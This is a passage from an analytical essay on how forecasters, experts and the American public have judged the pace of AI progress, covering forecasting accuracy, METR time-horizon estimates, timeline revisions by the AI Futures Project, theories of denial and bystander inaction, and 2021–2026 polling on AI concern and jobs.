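One surprising result doesn't prove a forecaster wrong, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, but four are stronger evidence. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would give all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. These chances are too low, because the same advances in language models raised all the scores. The chance of all four still can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters therefore did badly even if the results were closely linked, while the experts may have been partly unlucky.

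Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts were also further off than the superforecasters on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Perhaps specialists expect a lot of progress in their own field, which made the AI experts' forecasts more accurate and the climate experts' less so.

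The institute also compared the participants with two simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend line. This partly supports Schrittwieser's advice to trust the trend over the commentators. The institute adds that the simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, and AI test scores are not rare events and do not change slowly.

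Participants who did well on the short-term questions and those who did badly did not differ noticeably in their views about the risk of human extinction. So a good short-term record is little reason to trust someone's view of long-term risk, whether that view is alarmed or calm.

### The 80% time horizon in 2026

The institute now surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to predict the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that any model would have by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of 1.5 hours. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

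On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median forecast for December and 18 minutes below the experts'. The experts and superforecasters could still have been right if progress had then almost stopped, but it probably didn't. Naam's converted test scores imply 80% horizons of roughly six and nine hours for recent models from Google and OpenAI, though METR has not measured these.

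The experts' answer doesn't look like exponential growth bias, because the median expert in effect expected a doubling every seven months, which matches METR's original trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, and a little over eight months of the year remained. METR had already reported a faster trend in January, with a doubling every 131 days for models since 2023. If the 80% horizon had followed that trend, it would have reached nearly six hours by the end of December.

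Asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Eight hours is only about 1.2 doublings beyond 3.4 hours, so the experts' two answers imply that the horizon would double every seven months until December 2026 and then take between two and a half and just over three years to double again. These are medians from separate questions, so possibly no single expert believed exactly this, but the panel evidently expected a sharp slowdown soon.

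People who work closely with measurements of AI progress can also underestimate it. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote down her predictions for 2026 on 14 January. Within weeks, she thought the ones about software engineering were "much too conservative".

Forecasting itself is another example. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and he suspected they were the wrong tool for the job. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he thought they were close. The Forecasting Research Institute had announced in July that AI agents probably matched skilled people on its own test. De Neufville has an interest in the matter because he has been working with a company that builds such agents, but AI agents also held five of the top ten places in a public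 forecasting contest in August.

### Moving the date

Some forecasters publish a date for much more powerful AI and revise it as evidence comes in. The best known are at the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, which describes a future in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

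According to FutureSearch, a company that helped write the scenario's timeline forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo pushed his median back to 2029 during 2025, and Eli Lifland pushed his back to about 2032. Gary Marcus celebrated the change in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* and repeated his verdict that the scenario was "a work of fiction, not a work of science".

In 2026 the dates came forward again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them by more than a year. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, hardly changed them. The largest revision came on 10 November, from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's forecasts show the whole sequence:

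| When he made it | What he was forecasting | His date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2027 most likely, median somewhat later |
| Later in 2025 | AI that programs better than an AI company's best engineers | Median of 2029 |
| December 2025 | AI so good at programming that a company would rather lose its human programmers than give it up | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
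| August 2026 | AI researchers so good that a company would rather lose its human ones | Even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | Probably 2027 |

By November, all the forecasters behind the update expected the last of these milestones in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Later that month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

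The AI Futures Project changed its mind mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues worked out from it that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, their forecasting model had given this a chance of under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. They tried several ways of projecting the new rate. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment along a straight line gave a date in the second half of 2027, and extending what staff say about their own productivity gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

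These predictions are new, and nobody knows yet whether they are more accurate than the old ones. They also depend heavily on METR's estimate for one company, and that estimate has a wide range. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted these would change the broad conclusion.

A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because anyone who can should revise immediately. In 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast later, and in 2026 he moved it earlier, roughly as one would expect from someone following noisy evidence. Repeated revisions in the same direction would suggest that he kept reacting too little.

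The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many people reacted too little. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting about their own pace, and tells his readers, "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." But he worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

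Informed opinion varies widely. In the institute's spring survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as AI that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI at least this capable will arrive before 2028. The panel answered before METR's report appeared, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of two decades.

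The February 2020 comparison divides people into those who watch the trend and those who don't. The panel members don't fit this division well, because they watch the trend, yet most of them still don't expect what the people raising the alarm expect. The panel members have also raised their estimates of AI's importance since the summer of 2025, superforecasters more than experts, while the public's estimates have barely changed.

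### Predictions that came too early

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a running scorecard on the website AI Forecast Ledger, marks Hinton's prediction as missed. By mid-August 2026 the site had settled 5 of the 12 predictions it tracks, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. The other misses were Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

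The site says it logs the "loudest" predictions, which are usually extreme, so its hit rate of one in five may understate how well forecasters do overall. It also marks each prediction as a hit or a miss, so one that comes true six months late counts the same as one that never comes true. Calling Altman's prediction a miss is a bit harsh, since he wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce that year.

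In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. His own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow. Company leaders mostly expected progress a little too soon. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

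Some predictions from outside the companies were too early by similar amounts. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt recalled seeing fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by that August. By METR's main estimate, the leading models reached that level six months later.

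Progress was also slower at first than *AI 2027* predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the events the scenario places in 2027 would have happened between late 2027 and mid-2029. By November, however, they judged that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

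### Are jobs harder to predict than test scores?

The olympiad forecasts might suggest that people underestimate what AI will be able to do, and Hinton's prediction might suggest that they overestimate its effect on work. Hinton made two predictions at once, about how well AI would read scans and about whether hospitals would still need radiologists. Being right about the first would not have made him right about the second, because radiologists do more than read scans, and hospitals have to decide whether to trust a machine with a diagnosis.

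But Musk's prediction was about capability, and it greatly overestimated the pace of progress, as did many of the figures in *AI 2027*. The low forecasts also come mostly from superforecasters and survey panels, and the high ones from company leaders, who gain from high expectations. The apparent difference between test scores and jobs may therefore just reflect who made the predictions.

Very few predictions about jobs have been settled, either. Amodei's forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs dates from May 2025, and nobody can judge it wrong until 2030. A fairer comparison would use the same people for both kinds of question. The 2022 tournament will make that possible, because its participants also predicted what share of people in rich countries will be in the labour force in 2030.

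Test scores can mislead because developers train models to do well on popular tests. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. OpenAI no longer considers it a good measure, partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training. METR found that the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic checks. If their judgment replaced those checks, the time horizon of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, would fall from about 50 minutes to about 8. Someone who predicted too low a score on such a test may therefore have been closer to the truth about how useful the models would be.

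That can't explain the largest miss in the 2022 tournament, which was the olympiad result. The olympiad sets new problems every year, so no model could have seen the 2025 problems in training. Both groups had given this result the lowest odds.

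## What denial means, and why groups fail to react

People who make the February 2020 comparison often say the public is in denial about AI. Few people would say that of the experts who had the measurements and expected AI progress to slow sharply in 2026. "Denial" can mean several things, and some of them don't involve a mistake.

### Three kinds of denial

The sociologist Stanley Cohen grew up in a white family in apartheid South Africa and wondered why people who read the same newspapers and walked the same streets apparently didn't see what he saw. His book *States of Denial* (2001), about how people respond to news of atrocities, distinguishes three kinds of denial.

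Literal denial is the claim that something did not happen or is not true. In interpretive denial, a person accepts the facts but gives them another meaning, like an official who admits to "moderate physical pressure" but not to torture. In implicatory denial, a person accepts both the facts and their meaning but not what should follow from them. One of Cohen's examples is a passenger on the underground who sees a mugging, knows what it is, and decides that stopping it is someone else's job.

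All three have equivalents in AI. Someone who says that AI models have not improved since 2023 is denying a fact. Someone who agrees that a model finished a week's worth of programming, but dismisses this as mere autocomplete, is denying the meaning of a fact.

The political scientist Yascha Mounk gives an example of the third kind from his own life. Most of *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* attacks people who play down AI, but near the end he admits he finds it hard to act on what he believes. He isn't a programmer, he struggles to work out whom to talk to, and most articles in his magazine, Persuasion, don't touch on AI.

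The AI industry may be another example. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and their companies went on building more powerful models. AI companies often reply that less careful people would otherwise get there first. Carrying on may be the right response to the danger if that is true, but otherwise that reply is one of the justifications that Cohen counts as implicatory denial.

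Cohen's categories describe what people say and do, and leave open whether they are right. He points out that many denials are true and made in good faith. This matters even more for AI than for his own subject, where investigators can often find out whether a massacre happened. Much of what people are supposedly denying about AI, such as mass unemployment by 2030, is a forecast, and a person can reject a forecast without denying any fact.

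Cohen also describes a "denial paradox". To call "I didn't know" a denial, one has to assume that the speaker did know. Taken strictly, people are in denial about AI only if they already know, at some level, how fast it is improving. Someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 is probably out of date rather than in denial.

### Other reasons for doing nothing

Suppose an accountant has made no plans for AI. She may never have seen a model do her kind of work. She may have tried one on a client's accounts and found too many errors to trust it. She may expect to lose her job but be unable to afford retraining, or she may be relying on her professional body to tell her when to act. Or she may believe everything Shumer wrote and keep putting off making plans. Only the last of these is denial, but all of them look the same to an observer. Cohen similarly warns that silence can look like indifference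 even in people who care intensely.

A demonstration might change her mind if she hasn't seen a current model. If she already expects to lose her job, it would only depress her, and she would need money or a realistic alternative to act.

Cohen allows that "there's nothing I can do about it" may be correct. An ordinary newspaper reader can't stop death squads in Colombia, and it might be stupid to try to stop a mugging. He judges people differently when they know what they should do, have the means to do it and run no risk. Few members of the public are in that position with AI, since the people raising the alarm disagree about what to do. Some recommend buying an AI subscription, while others want to stop companies from building superintelligence. Governments and AI companies come closer because they have far more means to act.

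Relying on other people's judgment can also be sensible. Most people can't check METR's confidence intervals, just as they couldn't check an epidemiologist's model in 2020. Someone who adopted the median view of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel this spring would have expected artificial general intelligence in about 2050. That forecast may be badly wrong, but it is reasonable for a non-specialist to adopt the typical expert's view.

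### The charge of "AI denialism"

In late 2025 Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs Unanimous AI, accused the public of denial in two similar essays, *The rise of AI denialism* in Big Think and *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk* in VentureBeat. He wrote that mixed reviews of GPT-5, mostly from casual users who judged it by surface flaws, had led pundits to declare that progress was slowing, that AI was a bubble and that its output was "slop". He thought people believed this because they were in the first stage of grief over the prospect of humans losing "cognitive supremacy".

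Rosenberg was right about the slowdown. METR measured some of the fastest AI progress on record in the following year. He is also hard to dismiss as a salesman, because he has warned about superintelligence for over a decade and says he too feels AI is getting too smart too fast.

But he treats three separate claims as one. AI can improve quickly while investors pay too much for AI companies and people fill the internet with bad AI pictures. His evidence against a bubble includes a Deloitte survey in which 85% of organisations had raised their AI spending in 2025 and 91% planned to raise it again. One would expect the same during a bubble. He also cites McKinsey's finding that 20% of organisations already got tangible value from generative AI, but this means 80% did not.

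The psychology is the weakest part of Rosenberg's argument. He offers no interviews or surveys to show that the doubters are afraid, or that fear caused their doubts. Richard Stevens, a lawyer, replied in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) that Rosenberg's Big Think essay doesn't name a single denialist. He also noticed that Rosenberg switches between "denialism", the rejection of established facts, and "denial", a way of coping with something painful, though evidence of one isn't evidence of the other. Stevens says real denialism would be a claim like "AI systems never improve", which most critics don't make.

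In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" for the habit of explaining why someone is wrong before showing that they are. The main problem is that anyone can do it. A sceptic could just as easily say that Rosenberg sees a revolution because he has spent his career on AI. The grief theory is especially flexible. In Noema's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, the philosopher Benjamin Bratton applies all the stages to AI, as responses to losing old beliefs about intelligence. If anger and bargaining count as symptoms along with denial, almost any honest objection can be dismissed as grief.

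The theory that fear causes doubt about AI could be tested. If it is right, people whose jobs are most exposed to AI should doubt its progress more than equally well-informed people whose jobs aren't exposed. Their doubts should also shrink if a researcher pays them for accurate forecasts. But forecasting records suggest that people can underestimate AI without fearing it, because the superforecasters who badly underestimated its chances at the mathematical olympiad had no obvious reason to be upset by the result.

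Mounk uses the same label but argues against the claims themselves, so readers can judge his replies without guessing at anyone's feelings. He divides denialism into the claims that AI is incompetent, that it is just a "stochastic parrot" repeating likely sequences of words, and that it won't affect the economy much. He calls the first plainly wrong. Against the second, he argues that a machine that does weeks of skilled work in moments will change the world however it works. An essay in The Philosophical Salon similarly answers critics who think AI art can't speak to the human condition by pointing out that people once made the same argument against photography.

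Mounk is less convincing on the third claim. He concedes that widespread disruption of office work was "so far conspicuous by its absence", and explains the delay by regulation and the time organisations need to change. The economists he disagrees with accept the same facts but expect a longer delay or smaller effects. They disagree with him about premise 4 of the comparison, and calling their view denialism doesn't help to settle that.

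The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots", rejects the label. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Bender (2026) argues that it portrays opponents of AI as frightened, badly informed or wishful, when in fact they are fighting it. She mentions unions that resist the introduction of AI without workers' consent, and activists who organise against data centres. These people are reacting to AI, though not in the way Shumer recommends, so premise 3 is wrong about them.

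Bender also rejects a request from Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, that critics try as hard as they can to make AI work before they judge it. She says it isn't her job to test companies' products for them. This is fair if the complaint is about stolen artwork or working conditions, which would be just as bad if the models were brilliant. But it puts her at a disadvantage in arguments about what the newest models can do, because she has to rely on other people's tests.

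### The smoke-filled room

Denial happens in an individual's mind. People can also fail to react because of how they behave in a group, even when each of them would have acted if alone. In pluralistic ignorance, people hide their own doubts and take others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong.

The best-known demonstration is an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, published in 1968. Students were filling in a questionnaire when smoke started entering the room. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. Only 10% did when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three ordinary students. Someone reported the smoke in only three of those groups (38%), although it became thick enough to make the students cough.

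If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98). Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap between 98% and the observed 38% is much too large to be luck.

It is often reasonable to treat other people's calm as information. Suppose a student thinks there is an even chance that the smoke means fire, and knows that nobody raises false alarms. If the other two students are judging for themselves, and each would report a real fire 75% of the time, their silence cuts the chance of fire to about 6%. But if they are taking their cue from everyone else, and each would report it only 10% of the time, their silence should cut the chance only to about 45%. The other two look equally calm in both cases, so the student can't tell how much their silence should lower the estimate.

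In interviews afterwards, the students who had stayed in their seats said they had decided it wasn't a fire. They suggested steam, or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. In Cohen's terms this is interpretive denial, and the students probably arrived at it partly by looking at each other.

Later research supports the general finding but shows a smaller effect. *The Bystander-Effect*, a meta-analysis of studies from the 1960s to 2010, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. By a standard conversion, the difference between 75% and 10% in the smoke experiment is about 1.8 standard deviations, roughly five times as large. The effect was weaker when people thought the situation was dangerous, and in some such emergencies it disappeared.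 Groups seem to fail to react mostly when they aren't sure that anything is wrong.

Many of these studies measure whether people help a stranger, and bystanders may hold back because they expect someone else to help. That explanation fits the smoke experiment less well, because the smoke threatened everyone in the room.

### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm

Yudkowsky based his 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, on the smoke experiment. He argues that smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. In his view, an alarm works because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

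He concludes that people who see smoke and stay put misunderstand their own hesitation. They think they are unsure whether there is a fire. If that were the reason, he argues, they should hesitate even more at a fire alarm, which is weaker evidence than smoke, but they get up and leave. He thinks fear of embarrassment holds them back. Since no event will make it socially safe to worry about advanced AI, people who wait for one will wait too long. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes the choice he offers: "You can either act despite that, or not act."

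Yudkowsky adds an argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien fleet that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it at once. Someone who preferred to wait would need a schedule showing what to do and when. Yudkowsky suspects that people who say it is too early to work on AI safety have no such schedule and are procrastinating.

Readers raised good objections in the comments. One pointed out that schools drill children to leave when the bell rings, so people may obey alarms out of habit. This undermines Yudkowsky's inference, because embarrassment isn't the only difference between reacting to an alarm and reacting to smoke. Another reader said fire alarms made him feel even more awkward than smoke did, and he normally ignored them. The students' own explanations don't fit the essay very well either, since they said they had decided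 there was no fire. But people may not admit to embarrassment, or even notice it.

Yudkowsky also argues that experts often think a breakthrough is far away shortly before it happens. Wilbur Wright, for example, told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. A reader replied with the example of a 20-sided die. Someone who keeps rolling until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls on average, even just before the roll that succeeds, so being surprised by that roll isn't a mistake. But the chance of a 1 within the next ten rolls is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). This supports Yudkowsky's case, because a person who prepares only for the average wait will often be too late.

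His prediction that no signal would win general agreement has held up fairly well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists achievements that people once proposed as signs that human-level AI was near, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI has now done all of them, and none persuaded most people. But people were right to ignore some of these signals. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and anyone who treated that as an alarm would have been decades early.

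In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued that a fire alarm is the wrong way to think about the public conversation on AI. She questioned how much of the inaction comes from embarrassment, and thought that many things short of an alarm could help a group start to act. Events in early 2020 support both points. Most people did not react to WHO's emergency declaration, but did a few weeks later, after smaller signals such as cancelled conferences, falling share prices and deaths close to home.

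### The first person to stand up

The blogger Jacob Falkovich tried to provide one of those signals in *Seeing the Smoke*, published on his blog Putanumonit on 27 February 2020. He wrote that what people around you believe can differ from physical reality, "the reality of coffee beans and viruses". He told readers who would sit in a smoky room until someone else got up that he was there to be that person. He reminded them that he wasn't prone to panics. He had prepared modestly, by selling some shares, buying a month's supplies and holding off booking flights for April.

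This was a sensible way to break pluralistic ignorance, whichever explanation of it is right. It showed readers who feared embarrassment that they weren't alone, and it showed readers who were looking for information that someone they trusted was worried. But two days earlier the CDC had already told Americans to prepare, and by the end of that week US share prices were about 13% below their peak. When Falkovich (2020) reposted *Seeing the Smoke* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called the epidemic partly a test run for how people would react to a real existential risk.

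By 2026, the public argument about AI hardly resembles the silent room in Latané and Darley's experiment. Leading researchers have warned of extinction, and tens of millions of people have seen Shumer's essay, while others publicly dismiss the danger. Someone who hears both sides and does not react may have been persuaded by those who dismiss it.

Pluralistic ignorance could still be common in smaller groups. Everyone in an office might fear for their job but say nothing in front of the manager, and each might take the others' silence to mean they aren't worried. To find out, a researcher would have to ask people how worried they are and how worried they think their colleagues are, whereas an ordinary poll on AI includes only the first question. A large gap between the answers would be good evidence of pluralistic ignorance.

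If the gap exists, telling people about it may help. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes an experiment in which some new university students discussed how students misread each other's attitudes to alcohol, while others discussed how to make decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking significantly less than the second. The result relies on the students' own reports. Drinking is also a habit they could change by themselves, whereas an office worker who learns that her colleagues are also afraid of AI still has to decide what to do about it.

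### Expecting things to go on as usual

Normalcy bias is the tendency to expect that things will go on as usual, even after a warning. The idea comes from research on floods, fires and other disasters, where people often carry on with what they were doing, or ask others about the warning, before they leave. Those warnings usually concern the next few hours or days, so the research is a poor guide to how people respond to a warning about the next five years.

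It is also hard to tell this bias from good judgment. Before 2020, Americans who expected each new outbreak to fade were usually right. The expectation becomes a bias only when someone keeps it despite evidence that should change it. An American who was still planning a normal spring by the second week of March 2020 was probably showing that bias. People disagree about what evidence should be enough to change expectations about AI, so they also disagree about whether a doubter is showing normalcy bias or sensible scepticism. The lack of disruption that Mounk found in offices is a reason to expect more of the same, though a weak one if employers are just slow to change.

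### Avoiding bad news

People sometimes choose not to find out. Cohen gives the example of taking a different route to avoid seeing homeless beggars. He doesn't think this is always wrong, because nobody could live in constant awareness of every starving child. Economists have found that investors check their portfolios less often after the market falls, and call this the ostrich effect.

This could well happen with AI. A translator who fears that a model can do her job has an obvious reason not to try it. But not everyone who stays away from AI is avoiding bad news. Mounk's main example is the New Yorker writer Jia Tolentino, who wrote that she had never used ChatGPT and found AI "frankly gross". He compares her to a priest who denounces the railways and boasts that he has never taken a train. Her stated reason is disgust, though, and she had clearly read plenty of bad news about AI. She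 lacked information about what the tools could do.

More publicity should help if people simply haven't heard how good the models are, but if they are avoiding the subject, more frightening publicity may drive them further away. Cohen saw how little information could achieve when he worked on a report about the torture of Palestinian detainees. The report had an enormous impact in the media, but the silence returned very soon afterward.

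### Judging by old tools

The simplest explanation for calm about AI is that people have not seen the current models. Shumer blamed this on free versions. In *Nobody's Thinking Enough About AI*, from early 2025, the programmer John Loeber argued that people also miss the improvement because it comes in small steps and the ChatGPT window always looks the same. He suggested that anyone who went back to GPT-3 would be shocked by how immature it was. Covid gave people more visible signs of change, such as closed schools and empty shelves.

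Even regular users can get a misleading impression of AI if they use it for only one thing. Mounk found that chatbots were very good at translation but bad at finding half-remembered quotations, and that they tended to invent quotations instead. Someone who used them only to look up quotations would have thought the technology useless.

Loeber and Shumer offer their own experience rather than data on what the public has tried. An experiment could test Loeber's claim by giving a random half of a group the best available model for a month and then asking everyone what they expect from AI. If Loeber is right, the half with the model should expect faster progress than the other half.

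Loeber also gives a less charitable explanation. He describes fellow programmers who had used Cursor, a coding tool, and said that it couldn't handle deep, complex problems. He calls this "willful cope". Their claim may have been accurate for the tool in early 2025, but if they meant that it would never handle such problems, they were wrong, given what models can do now.

People with good access to AI aren't always alarmed, either. Epoch AI's staff had the newest tools and strong reasons to examine them closely, yet they judged that no model met their standard for an employee. Old software or a refusal to look can't explain that judgment.

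## What the public believes about AI

Premise 3 of the February 2020 comparison is that the public isn't reacting to AI because people misjudge exponential growth. Whether the public is reacting is fairly easy to check, because pollsters have often asked Americans about AI. By 2026 most Americans said they were worried about AI, expected it to destroy jobs and wanted companies to slow down, but far fewer named it as a top concern or had changed how they work.

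### Concern since 2021

The Pew Research Center regularly asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. In its survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. In November 2021, the figures were 37% and 18% (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The 2021 question was worded slightly differently, as it began with a short definition and used the term "computer programs" (Pew Research Center, 2026, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*).

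Nearly all of the rise in concern came soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In December 2022, 38% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, and by August 2023 it was 52%. The figure has stayed between 50% and 52% ever since. Between the summers of 2024 and 2026, it rose by only one point, while the time horizons METR measured for leading models went from minutes to well over eight hours.

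The question may explain some of this. A person who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now gives the same answer both times. Other questions have detected stronger feelings. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that half of Americans said they were worried about AI, and that the share who said they were angry about it rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

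The steady total also hides changes in opposite directions. These are the shares in each age group who told Pew they were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern about AI rose by 16 points in two years among adults under 30, but fell by 12 points over three years among people aged 50 to 64. The share of the older group who expected AI to reduce employment rose slightly between 2024 and 2026, so they haven't become more relaxed about jobs. They may have got used to AI in other parts of life.

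### How much the wording matters

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys that asked about AI in different ways. All five found more people negative than positive, but the positive share was about a tenth or a third depending on the question. When pollsters offer a middle answer, many people choose it and few give a positive one. Pew found that 9% were more excited than concerned, and a survey by Gallup and Bentley University found that 9% thought AI did more good than harm. When Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, 34% said more good and 55% said more harm.

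Roser used only surveys that choose people at random, and left out those from panels that anyone can join. In May 2026, 71% of respondents to a poll by The Economist and YouGov said AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, 2026, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*). This widely quoted figure calls for caution because YouGov recruits from a panel of volunteers. But AP-NORC, which recruits at random, got a similar result from 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow.

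Americans are also more worried about AI than people in most other countries. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, the median share who were more concerned than excited was 34%, and in South Korea it was 16%. Most of the people who complain that the public is complacent live in the United States, which is one of the countries where that complaint is least accurate.

### Jobs in general and one's own job

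Pew also asked how AI will affect the number of US jobs over the next 20 years. In June 2026, 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in August 2024. Another 5% expected more, 10% expected little difference and 14% weren't sure. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%.

Gallup and Bentley University surveyed 3,270 adults between 4 and 11 May, and 79% expected fewer jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). That is higher than Pew's figure for the next twenty years, probably because Pew offered a "not sure" option. Among those who gave Pew a definite answer, 83% expected fewer jobs. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May without specifying a period, and 65% expected a decrease, 18% an increase and 17% no effect.

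People are less afraid for themselves. In a survey of 4,531 adults that Reuters and Ipsos finished on 8 June, 53% were worried that AI could cost them or someone in their household a job, and 37% weren't (Reuters, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work*, 2026). Workers were even less worried about their own jobs. In February, Gallup asked 23,717 workers how likely it was that new technology would eliminate their current job within five years. *‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) reports that 18% said very or somewhat likely, up from 15% in 2025. In September, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% worried about technology making their job obsolete, up seven points from a year before and above the 22% in Axios' *New office lingo* (2023).

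| What people expect or fear | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer US jobs within 10 years | Gallup | 79% of adults |
| Fewer US jobs over 20 years | McClain and Park | 71% of adults |
| A job loss in their household | Reuters | 53% of adults |
| AI replacing jobs they rely on | Tech Newsday | 51% of adults |
| Their own job becoming obsolete | Saad | 27% of workers |
| Their own job going within five years | O'Brien and Sanders | 18% of workers |

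AI could destroy a lot of jobs and still leave most workers in theirs, so the answers in this table aren't necessarily evidence of denial, even though most people expect AI to take somebody else's job. Suppose the 18% who think they will probably lose their jobs within five years each put the chance at 60%, and everyone else puts it at 5%. The average is then about 15%, which amounts to expecting roughly one job in seven to disappear in that time. That would be a severe shock, yet 82% of these workers would have told Gallup that their own job was probably safe.

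Household size also explains some of the gap. If 27% of workers fear for their own job, and a household has two workers whose fears are unrelated, there is a 47% chance that at least one of them is afraid (1 − 0.73² ≈ 0.47). That isn't far from the Reuters figure.

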